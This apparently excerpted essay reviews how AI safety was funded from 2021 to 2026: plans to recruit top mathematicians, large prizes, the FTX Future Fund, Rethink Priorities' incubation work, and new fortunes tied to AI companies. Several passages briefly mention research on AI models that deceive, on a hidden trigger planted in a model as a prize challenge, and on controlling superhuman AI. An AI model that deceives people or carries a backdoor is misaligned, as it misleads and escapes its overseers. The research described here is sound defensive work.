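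Yudkowsky had slightly more hope for a credible promise to pay large sums afterwards to anyone who produced good work. Donors would not have to predict who would succeed, but they would still have to recognise real progress when they saw it. Yudkowsky also wrote that the field could not do this, and that a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise".

People on LessWrong argued about the same point. One participant thought that assessing even a trial period would take time from competent researchers, who were already scarce. Another found it laughable that safety researchers might decide Tao was not a good fit, when nobody had aligned a powerful AI and the researchers disagreed about how to do it. He added that the greatest mathematicians are famous for opening up new areas of thought. The first replied that English professors can tell whether Tao writes well, although he far outclasses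 them at mathematics. That comparison is weaker because alignment researchers had not agreed on what good work looked like.

### What happened when people asked

The case of Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, is the best evidence that a direct offer can work. Early in 2022 he wrote that he would need a technical problem too interesting to ignore before he gave time to alignment. Commenters on his blog asked him directly what it would take. Jan Leike of OpenAI then made him an offer, and he went to work there that year. Colbourn concluded that a serious offer seemed to be all it took. However, Aaronson had known about alignment for a long time, and Colbourn did not report what OpenAI paid him. His case is therefore a good reason to ask people, but it is weak evidence on whether to offer them $5 million.

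Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said on the company's podcast in March 2022 that he had spoken to Tao about AI safety, but did not say how Tao had answered. He imagined bringing together the world's best scientists, like "Avengers assembled", when AI approached a dangerous stage and developers might pause to analyse their systems. Colbourn feared that nobody would recognise that stage when it came, and wanted to assemble the scientists straight away.

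Other reports were less encouraging. One LessWrong participant said that people had offered a few leading researchers more than $500,000 a year. Computer science academics often refused because they already received such offers from companies, and some people reacted badly, he thought perhaps because they saw the money as a kind of bribe. Another participant had heard that Open Philanthropy once tried something similar and that distinguished academics produced useless research. These accounts are weak evidence because they are second-hand and lack names or detailed figures. A former recruiter for MIRI attributed its modest efforts to a lack of strong managers.

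One former supporter of hiring Tao later wanted to recruit a large number of doctoral students instead. He would promise 80 percent of them research posts for three to five years, and later give 80 percent of those people tenure, so almost two-thirds of the students would get permanent jobs. He thought that mathematicians who cared about money would already be in finance, but that many would change subject for a secure position before they were 35.

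Colbourn privately approached people and organisations but found nobody willing to run the fellowship, although a few prominent people were interested. As a fallback, he considered raising about $10 million from cryptocurrency investors and taking it directly to Tao. By the time he published, he thought a worldwide halt to the development of human-level AI was more urgent, though he still hoped somebody would try his plan.

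His figure soon looked less extravagant. GradientDissenter's 2025 estimate for hiring people away from AI companies is $28 million per person per year, and those people would already understand the technology. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* also recommends more competitive salaries, but its largest grants would pay for AI labour.

### Proposals to pay only for results

One of Nathan Young's commenters suggested in 2021 that donors give $100 million a year in prizes for interpretability, the study of what AI models compute and why. Judges would assess how much closer each piece of work brought people to understanding what a human-level AI was thinking, including its goals and reasons. Ideally the method would work automatically, without millions of hours of human labour. The judges would have to measure progress towards this goal before anyone had achieved it and before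 human-level AI existed.

The same commenter also suggested spending $100 million a year on certificates for good deeds of any kind, each at least a year old. People who could not wait for the money could sell their certificates to speculators, who would try to predict what the donors would pay. Someone objected that donors might reward a reckless project because it happened to turn out well. To avoid this, donors would have to pay less for a project that had risked harm, even if it caused none.

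In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, asked what alignment result a $1 billion prize should reward. The sum was an illustration, but he thought donors would be excited to fund such a prize if it were well designed. A suitable result might show how hard alignment is, improve the chances of solving it, or lead many people to do more relevant work while pursuing the prize.

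Karnofsky did not want to announce a prize before someone had thought hard about what it should reward. He thought a billion-dollar prize would pull researchers away from their existing work, which would be unfortunate if a different prize soon turned out to be better. He knew of fewer than ten people, including part-timers, who were comparing approaches to alignment closely enough to tell which prize would be best.

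### What a billion dollars might buy

A junior researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about sixteen hours in 2022 estimating what a prize of this size would achieve. The comparison was with the Millennium Prizes, $1 million each for solving seven famous mathematical problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000. The prize platform Superlinear had estimated that people had spent a million hours on one of them, the P versus NP problem. The researcher multiplied this by seven to get 7 million hours over about twenty years, then guessed how attractive an alignment prize would be by comparison:

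hours of research = relative attractiveness × 7 million

cost per hour = prize ÷ hours of research.

In the middle case, an alignment prize attracts one-fortieth of the total work that the Millennium Prizes have attracted, or half of what they attract in a year. In the optimistic case, to which the researcher gave a 5 percent chance, it attracts a quarter of that total. For comparison, the researcher estimated all previous work on AI safety since 2000 at about 1,560 person-years, or 3.1 million hours at 2,000 hours a year.

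| | Middling case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of research | 175,000 | 1.75 million |
| Addition to all previous AI safety work | 6% | 56% |
| Cost per hour with a $1 billion prize | $5,700 | $570 |
| Cost per hour if $100 million attracts as much work | $570 | $57 |
| Cost per hour if $100 million attracts 80% as much | $710 | $71 |

None of the inputs is well supported. The figure of 7 million hours is based on a rough estimate for one problem and the assumption that the other six were equally popular. The fractions of a fortieth and a quarter are guesses. The total for past safety work is based on another person's count of technical researchers, which the Rethink Priorities researcher increased by half to include everyone else. The study also treats a newcomer's hour as worth about as much as an existing alignment researcher's, on the grounds that a large prize might attract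 brilliant people.

The Millennium Prizes are also an odd benchmark. With $7 million on offer for 7 million hours of work, they would have cost $1 an hour. Mathematicians surely did not spend all that time for the money, and they were working on several of the problems long before the prizes were announced in 2000. Oliver Zhang, who advised on the study, pointed out that the prizes benefit from the problems' prestige among academics. The researcher agreed that this lowered the estimate somewhat, and later thought that existing prizes in alignment or machine learning would have been a better starting point.

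Salaries seem to compare well with most of these figures. An ordinary researcher who costs $200,000 a year, the amount Kirsten assumed for a charity's staff, costs $100 an hour. Even Colbourn's fellows would cost only $2,500 an hour. A billion dollars would pay for 200 fellows for a year, or 400,000 hours of work, more than twice as many as in the middling case. The study acknowledged that very high salaries might be the better choice because they buy something close to full-time work, while a prize may buy ten hours of someone's spare time.

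The calculation assumes that somebody wins. If nobody does, the donors keep the prize money and have paid only for running the contest, though the researcher worried that a failed prize would embarrass the field and make recruiting harder. The cost per hour hardly matters if somebody wins by solving a problem worth a billion dollars. The researcher was mildly excited about the idea, but only if somebody did it especially well, and recommended a prize ten to a hundred times smaller. An adviser preferred several contests of $10 million to one of $100 million, because mathematicians, philosophers and machine-learning researchers would respond to different questions.

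### Finding a question worth the money

The study identified the missing question as the main obstacle. Prizes have often succeeded with engineering problems where everyone can see whether a solution works. Teams invested about $100 million trying to win the $10 million Ansari X Prize, which went to the builders of a private spacecraft. Semafor reported in 2024 that three people had shared a $700,000 prize for deciphering burnt ancient Greek scrolls. One of them, the doctoral student Youssef Nader, said that none of the three knew Greek. They didn't need experts' approval to take part, and scholars could read the text they recovered.

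Smaller alignment problems can have prizes with similarly clear tests. The FTX Future Fund, the foundation financed by FTX's founders, suggested one prize for fully explaining an image-recognition network the size of Google's GoogLeNet, and another for a vision system that hardly ever makes mistakes on images designed to fool it and does no worse on ordinary ones. But neither result would necessarily show how to control an AI much more capable than its designers. Karnofsky thought that very little research was both relevant to the hardest parts of alignment and easy for outsiders to take up. He could not easily describe even a hypothetical experiment that would convince him an AI system was safe.

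The alternative is to let experts decide who wins. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, warned that outsiders would not devote themselves to a contest they could win only if five alignment researchers liked their answer. The Rethink Priorities researcher proposed three checks on any question before launch. Nearly all alignment researchers should accept the question, the intended entrants should like it, and someone very sceptical of such prizes should try to find fault with it. The first check alone would have ruled out most candidate questions, because the researchers did not agree on which ones mattered most.

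### The prizes and grants that followed

Smaller contests had similar difficulties. The Alignment Research Center held one in early 2022 on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of extracting information a model has learned when people cannot check the answer themselves. Colbourn thought a specific problem like this might attract the people he wanted. In contests run by the Center for AI Safety, researchers seemed more likely to enter when the subject was part of mainstream machine learning. Zhang advised waiting until a well-cited paper had defined a problem before offering a massive prize for solving it.

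For its AI Worldview Prize in 2022, the Future Fund published its own probabilities for three claims and offered $500,000 for analysis that changed those probabilities enough.

| Claim | Fund's probability | Prize if it fell to | Prize if it rose to |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop human-level AI by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects | 15% | 7% | 35% |
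| Human-level AI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Human-level AI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

An entrant met these thresholds by persuading the fund's staff, so nobody outside the fund could check the result. The staff resigned in November 2022 after FTX failed, and entrants asked whether anyone would read their work. One person asked Karnofsky whether Open Philanthropy would take over the judging.

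Prizes in 2025 and 2026 were for narrower problems. The AI company Martian offered $1 million for interpretability research, split between grants and awards for finished work. Martian focused on models that write code, because people can run code to see whether it works. Dwarkesh Patel and the trading firm Jane Street offered $50,000 to whoever found a hidden trigger they had planted in a model. They already knew the answer, so judging was easy.

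Oscar Delaney returned to the billion-dollar prize in *AI safety prizes* (July 2026). He considered offering perhaps billions for solving alignment, paid only if a diverse panel of safety researchers was highly certain that somebody had done it. But he doubted anyone could specify a solution in enough detail, and expected progress to come in many small steps that a single final prize would not reward. He preferred prizes for hardware, such as a device that lets a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. Engineers can state what such a device must do and how much it may cost.

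Delaney gave donors a new reason to pay later. If their investments grew quickly, the same money might fund more than twice as much work, and better AI systems might help judge the entries. A commenter replied that the size of a prize mattered less than people thought. He said a popular blog's modest book-review contest had found good writers, while Open Philanthropy's well-paid essay prizes had disappointed him. He thought organisers should instead seek out likely entrants and give them quick feedback.

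Most of the new money for outside researchers came as ordinary grants. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started its Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. In 2026 it announced 60 grants and raised the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. Grants in the next round would range from £50,000 to £1 million (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). Four Canadian projects in the programme would receive up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for one- to three-year projects on detecting deception by AI models (*Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*).

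OpenAI also started a paid fellowship for outside safety researchers in 2026. According to crypto.news' *OpenAI launches paid safety fellowship*, fellows receive computing power and credits for OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. Colbourn, by contrast, had wanted to give his fellows passes to all the main safety organisations.

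## Which projects were built, and who paid for them

Two groups acted directly on the call for megaprojects, both starting in early 2022. The FTX Future Fund looked for people who could spend its money, and a team at Rethink Priorities studied project ideas and looked for people to carry them out. Neither group produced a project that spent $100 million a year.

### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried and three colleagues financed the FTX Future Fund, which opened in late February 2022. Nick Beckstead ran it with a small team that included William MacAskill. According to the fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the team planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle spend $1 billion. They especially wanted to fund projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is close to Todd's definition of a megaproject.

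FTX Future Fund (2022) published a list of projects it hoped to fund. The AI entries included prizes for technical problems, one of which came from Redwood Research's work. The fund also held a week-long competition for more ideas, offering $5,000 for each one it liked enough to add to the list. People suggested putting effective altruist books in 10,000 libraries, opening shared offices and founding a city. Six ideas won. Three of the winners had posted their ideas publicly, but none of those three ideas was among the 75 entries with the most votes on the forum.

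*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. The fund tried three ways of finding projects.

| Method | All grants | Total, $ million | Average, $ million | AI grants | AI total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting, in which outsiders recommend grants, most from their own budgets | 168 | 31 | 0.18 | 60 | 11 |
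| Open call for applications | 69 | 26 | 0.38 | 15 | 5 |
| Grants found by the fund's staff | 25 | 73 | 2.9 | 1 | 4 |

The staff row, with its single AI grant, comes from subtracting the other two rows from the fund's AI total of 76 grants and $20 million. AI received about 15 percent of the money, less than work on pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million) or on effective altruism itself ($34 million). The largest AI grant the fund described was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on language models. The fund also gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, for research on alignment theory.

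The open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4 percent of them. Beckstead and colleagues had hoped that technology entrepreneurs who sympathised with their aims would start new organisations, but few did. The team was happier with regranting, which took less than half as much staff time per dollar, although more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant. It planned to spend the rest of the year testing prizes and recruiting founders itself. Todd had thought leaders were scarcer than money, and the fund's first four months support his view.

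### Rethink Priorities' search for founders

Linch Zhang's team at Rethink Priorities set out to help create megaprojects that would reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The work cost about $721,000 in the first eleven months of 2022, when the team averaged about five staff, according to Rethink Priorities (2022). The team collected a few hundred ideas, cut them to about a hundred, and scored each on its possible impact, tractability, risk of harm, cost and fit with the team's skills. They then worked on some of the most promising ideas for about ten hours per idea.

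The team launched two small organisations. Condor Camp ran a workshop in Peru for 13 Brazilian university students, some of whom later started Brazil's first AI safety university group. Pathfinder advised mid-career people on finding more useful work and had reached 110 by the end of the year. A researcher also produced two ideas for recruiting people into AI safety on a large scale, but he moved to another job and nobody pursued the ideas.

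Zhang's most useful step for AI safety may have been persuading Rethink Priorities to set up a Special Projects team, which handles administration for outside founders. Impala's *Rethink Priorities* lists Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, among the projects the organization sponsored or incubated in 2023. The projects it supported had direct costs of $5.1 million that year. Founders of sponsored projects devised and controlled their own plans, and Rethink Priorities made the work easier.

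Zhang's team had already turned to smaller projects before FTX failed. They found it much easier to identify small projects that looked cost-effective than large ones, though their personal preferences also played a part. This is evidence that a lack of funding was not the only obstacle to large AI safety projects.

### Complaints about free spending

By spring 2022, effective altruist groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners, weekend retreats and transatlantic flights to conferences. Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, thought most of this spending was probably worth the money, but that it could damage the movement's reputation and its members' judgement. Both outsiders and committed members had complained to him that the spending looked wasteful and self-serving.

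Rosenfeld's worry about judgement was harder to answer. A student who organised a group devoted to the long-term future could get pay, free travel and almost any resources the group needed, which left little incentive to ask whether its ideas were true. He had met organisers who were not convinced by the ideas but were drawn by the money. He feared that the movement was coming to rely on a few grantmakers to notice mistakes, in a field where results take a long time to appear. People who lived on grants might also hesitate to criticise the donors.

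Some readers thought frugality could do as much damage. One said that when he joined, the movement's reluctance to pay for useful things made him doubt that people took their ideals seriously. Todd replied that frugality had worked as a sign of sincerity because it was hard to fake, and that the movement now needed another, such as giving away a tenth of one's income. Another reader wanted outside reviews of organisations and perhaps a system for whistleblowers.

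MacAskill answered the recent criticism in a forum post. He agreed that flippant talk about money and luxurious surroundings put people off, and praised Bankman-Fried for driving a Corolla. But he thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little. Even if the Future Fund gave away $300 million that year, that would be $1.2 billion less than the yearly return on the wealth of Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang.

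He gave an example of why a donor might accept many failures. Suppose a donor makes 100 grants of $100,000 and 99 achieve nothing. The last one reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20 percent more good per dollar than the donor's last-dollar benchmark. The donor has spent $10 million on the grants and gains the equivalent of $20 million:

gain = (1.2 − 1) × $100 million = $20 million.

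The argument works only if donors can recognise the successful project and stop funding the others, so Rosenfeld's worry about judgement remains. One person who replied to MacAskill thought the greater danger was that easy money would encourage deception and attract people willing to deceive. That warning was about people seeking money from the movement, but the fraud that came to light in November was committed by the main donor.

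### What FTX's failure changed

The Future Fund depended on its donors' continuing wealth. When FTX ran out of money in November 2022, the staff could no longer process grants and resigned. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quoted their open letter, in which they said there were probably many promised grants that the fund could not honour. The AI Worldview Prize was left without judges, although the fund had planned for a separate panel of skilled forecasters to look for good entries its staff missed.

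Zhang's team had enough money from other sources to last until the end of 2023, but donors had become far less willing to fund megaprojects. The team renamed itself the Existential Security Team and stopped focusing on megaprojects. *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team's strategy* (Snodin 2023) allotted 65 percent of the team's time to helping people start projects of whatever size seemed promising. The team soon narrowed this work to AI projects.

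The results for 2023 were modest. Snodin writes in *Incubating AI x-risk projects* that the incubation team seriously considered 19 of about 300 listed ideas and sought founders for four. One founding team was due to start in January 2024, with about $65,000, to prepare students for careers in American policy. The incubation team also ran an AI advocacy project itself. The search for projects and founders took about 2.5 person-years, and Snodin estimated that five full-time staff could launch roughly two projects a year.

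After that, the team no longer looked for outside founders by default. Money was harder to raise than Snodin had expected, and funders were sceptical of incubation. AI projects also needed founders who knew the subject, had contacts in it and cared enough about extreme risks to avoid making them worse, which ruled out many experienced entrepreneurs. A reader later noticed that Rethink Priorities no longer listed anyone under existential security, and was told that its work on AI continued elsewhere in the organisation.

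### Organisations that came close

Several other organisations resemble the proposals of 2021. People in that debate wanted a new project that would spend $100 million a year of donors' money mainly on AI safety. The table compares each organisation with that goal.

| Organisation | Did the debate propose it? | $100 million a year? | Donors' money? | Mainly for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, it already existed | Yes | No, mostly investors and customers | Disputed |
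| Redwood Research | No, it already existed | No, about a tenth | Yes | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety | Only the idea of buying computing power | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | A similar laboratory | Perhaps on paper | No, the company | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Almost | No, mostly the government | Yes, including security |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | It has raised enough | No, investors | It says so, but it aims to build superintelligence |

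Anthropic received by far the most money from FTX in this group, though FTX was buying shares rather than making a grant. Bankman-Fried invested $500 million when the company was worth $3.4 billion, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). The investment was 25 times what the Future Fund had granted for AI by June 2022. Anthropic says its purpose is to make advanced AI safe, but it makes money by building and selling some of the most capable models in the world.

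The managers of the bankrupt exchange FTX sold its Anthropic stake in 2024 to help repay customers and creditors. A company with ties to the government of Abu Dhabi bought more than half of the shares in the first sale, which totaled $884 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The remaining shares sold for $452 million, bringing the total to about $1.3 billion, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*. Just before Anthropic went public in November 2026, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* that the buyers could gain $35 billion, more than twice the $16.5 billion that Todd had counted for all of FTX's founders in 2021. One buyer, the Dubai property developer Hussain Sajwani, paid $50 million for shares that he valued at $3 billion after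 the listing, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

Redwood Research, which one of Young's commenters had thought most able to grow, remained small. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that started in 2022, lends safety researchers a cluster of 256 graphics processors. FTX gave the center $6.5 million, and the exchange's new managers later investigated whether they could recover the money.

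OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured, spread over four years. Much like the laboratory that one of Young's commenters had proposed, the team was meant to work out how people could control AI systems far smarter than themselves. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, so the promise is weak evidence of what OpenAI spent. Sutskever then co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion from investors by April 2025.

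The British government started what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million. By 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. Of these safety organisations, it came closest to being a megaproject without selling AI or promising investors a return. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for its alignment grants, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the grant money.

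The debate did little to bring about these organisations. Anthropic and Redwood were already operating when Todd wrote his thread. The British institute grew out of a government's interest in AI, and Safe Superintelligence out of investors' interest. The clearest products of the debate are Zhang's team and the small groups it launched. The Future Fund had similar aims and involved some of the debate's leading figures, but it did not operate long enough to show whether its methods could produce anything larger.

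### Who can give the money away

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, kept funding the field after FTX failed. Kim reports in The Counterfactual that the funder's technical AI safety team gave away $140 million in a year with three investigators, the staff who find and assess grants. That is more than $100 million a year of donors' money, but it goes to many separate organisations, so the nearest thing to an AI safety megaproject is a grant programme.

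Two much larger sources of funding have since appeared. Kim puts the OpenAI Foundation's shares in OpenAI at $180 billion, nearly four times everything Todd counted in 2021. The foundation has promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, but has set no date for spending it. Its first large round of grants, in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 American community organisations, a tiny part of its wealth and not for alignment research. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Anthropic's stock market listing will make their shares easier to sell, but the pledge does not commit them to AI safety or to any timetable.

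Kim estimates that the whole field has only 30 to 60 grantmakers. Julian Hazell, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker whose team had tripled its grants, wrote that the team had also tripled its staff, but that a shortage of grantmakers' time still often limited its work. If so, the number of grantmakers limits spending more directly than the number of good projects does, at least for now.

A rough calculation suggests how large the shortage could become. Coefficient Giving's three investigators handled about $47 million each. If the OpenAI Foundation paid out 2 percent of its shares' value each year, the rate Todd used for a permanent fund, it would give $3.6 billion a year. Spending all of that on AI safety at the same pace would take 77 investigators, more than Kim thinks the field has. But the foundation will spend much of its money on other things, and larger grants need fewer decisions.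 The Future Fund's staff gave away $73 million in 25 grants, while the regrantors gave away $31 million in 168. The smaller number of decisions is a practical argument for megaprojects that Todd's original case left out, though a mistake about one very large grant also costs more.

Kim wants to train more grantmakers through a fellowship and a course, give more outsiders budgets to distribute, and help donors on Manifund judge whom to trust. The Future Fund's experience suggests that regranting can save staff time. It is less clear that regranting produces enough good grantmakers, since so many of the fund's regrantors didn't use their budgets in the first few months.

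AI companies and their owners may limit how their money is used. Kim's plan for the OpenAI Foundation would pay for campaigns to regulate the companies whose shares provide the money. In a note on her contest entry, she wrote that the foundation might not let her carry out the plan even if she were in charge, and that this showed why nobody should rely on AI companies' foundations to make AI go well. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports AI regulation, but Kim reports that the group could not use it in the 2026 midterm elections.

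A reader of The Counterfactual went further, arguing that non-profits with this money would at best align AI with the interests of its owners, and that the public would have no say in how they spent it. This is too sweeping, because a donor can let others choose the recipients. OpenAI helped pay for the British alignment grants, but the institute ran the selection and outside experts reviewed the proposals. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that is developing an alternative to the kind of AI OpenAI sells.

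Even with independent selection, a field can lose funding when its donors' wealth falls. One of the two fortunes behind the 2021 proposals vanished in 2022. The new fortunes consist largely of shares in two competing AI companies, so both could shrink at once in an industry slump or under strict safety laws, which some of the money might help to pass.
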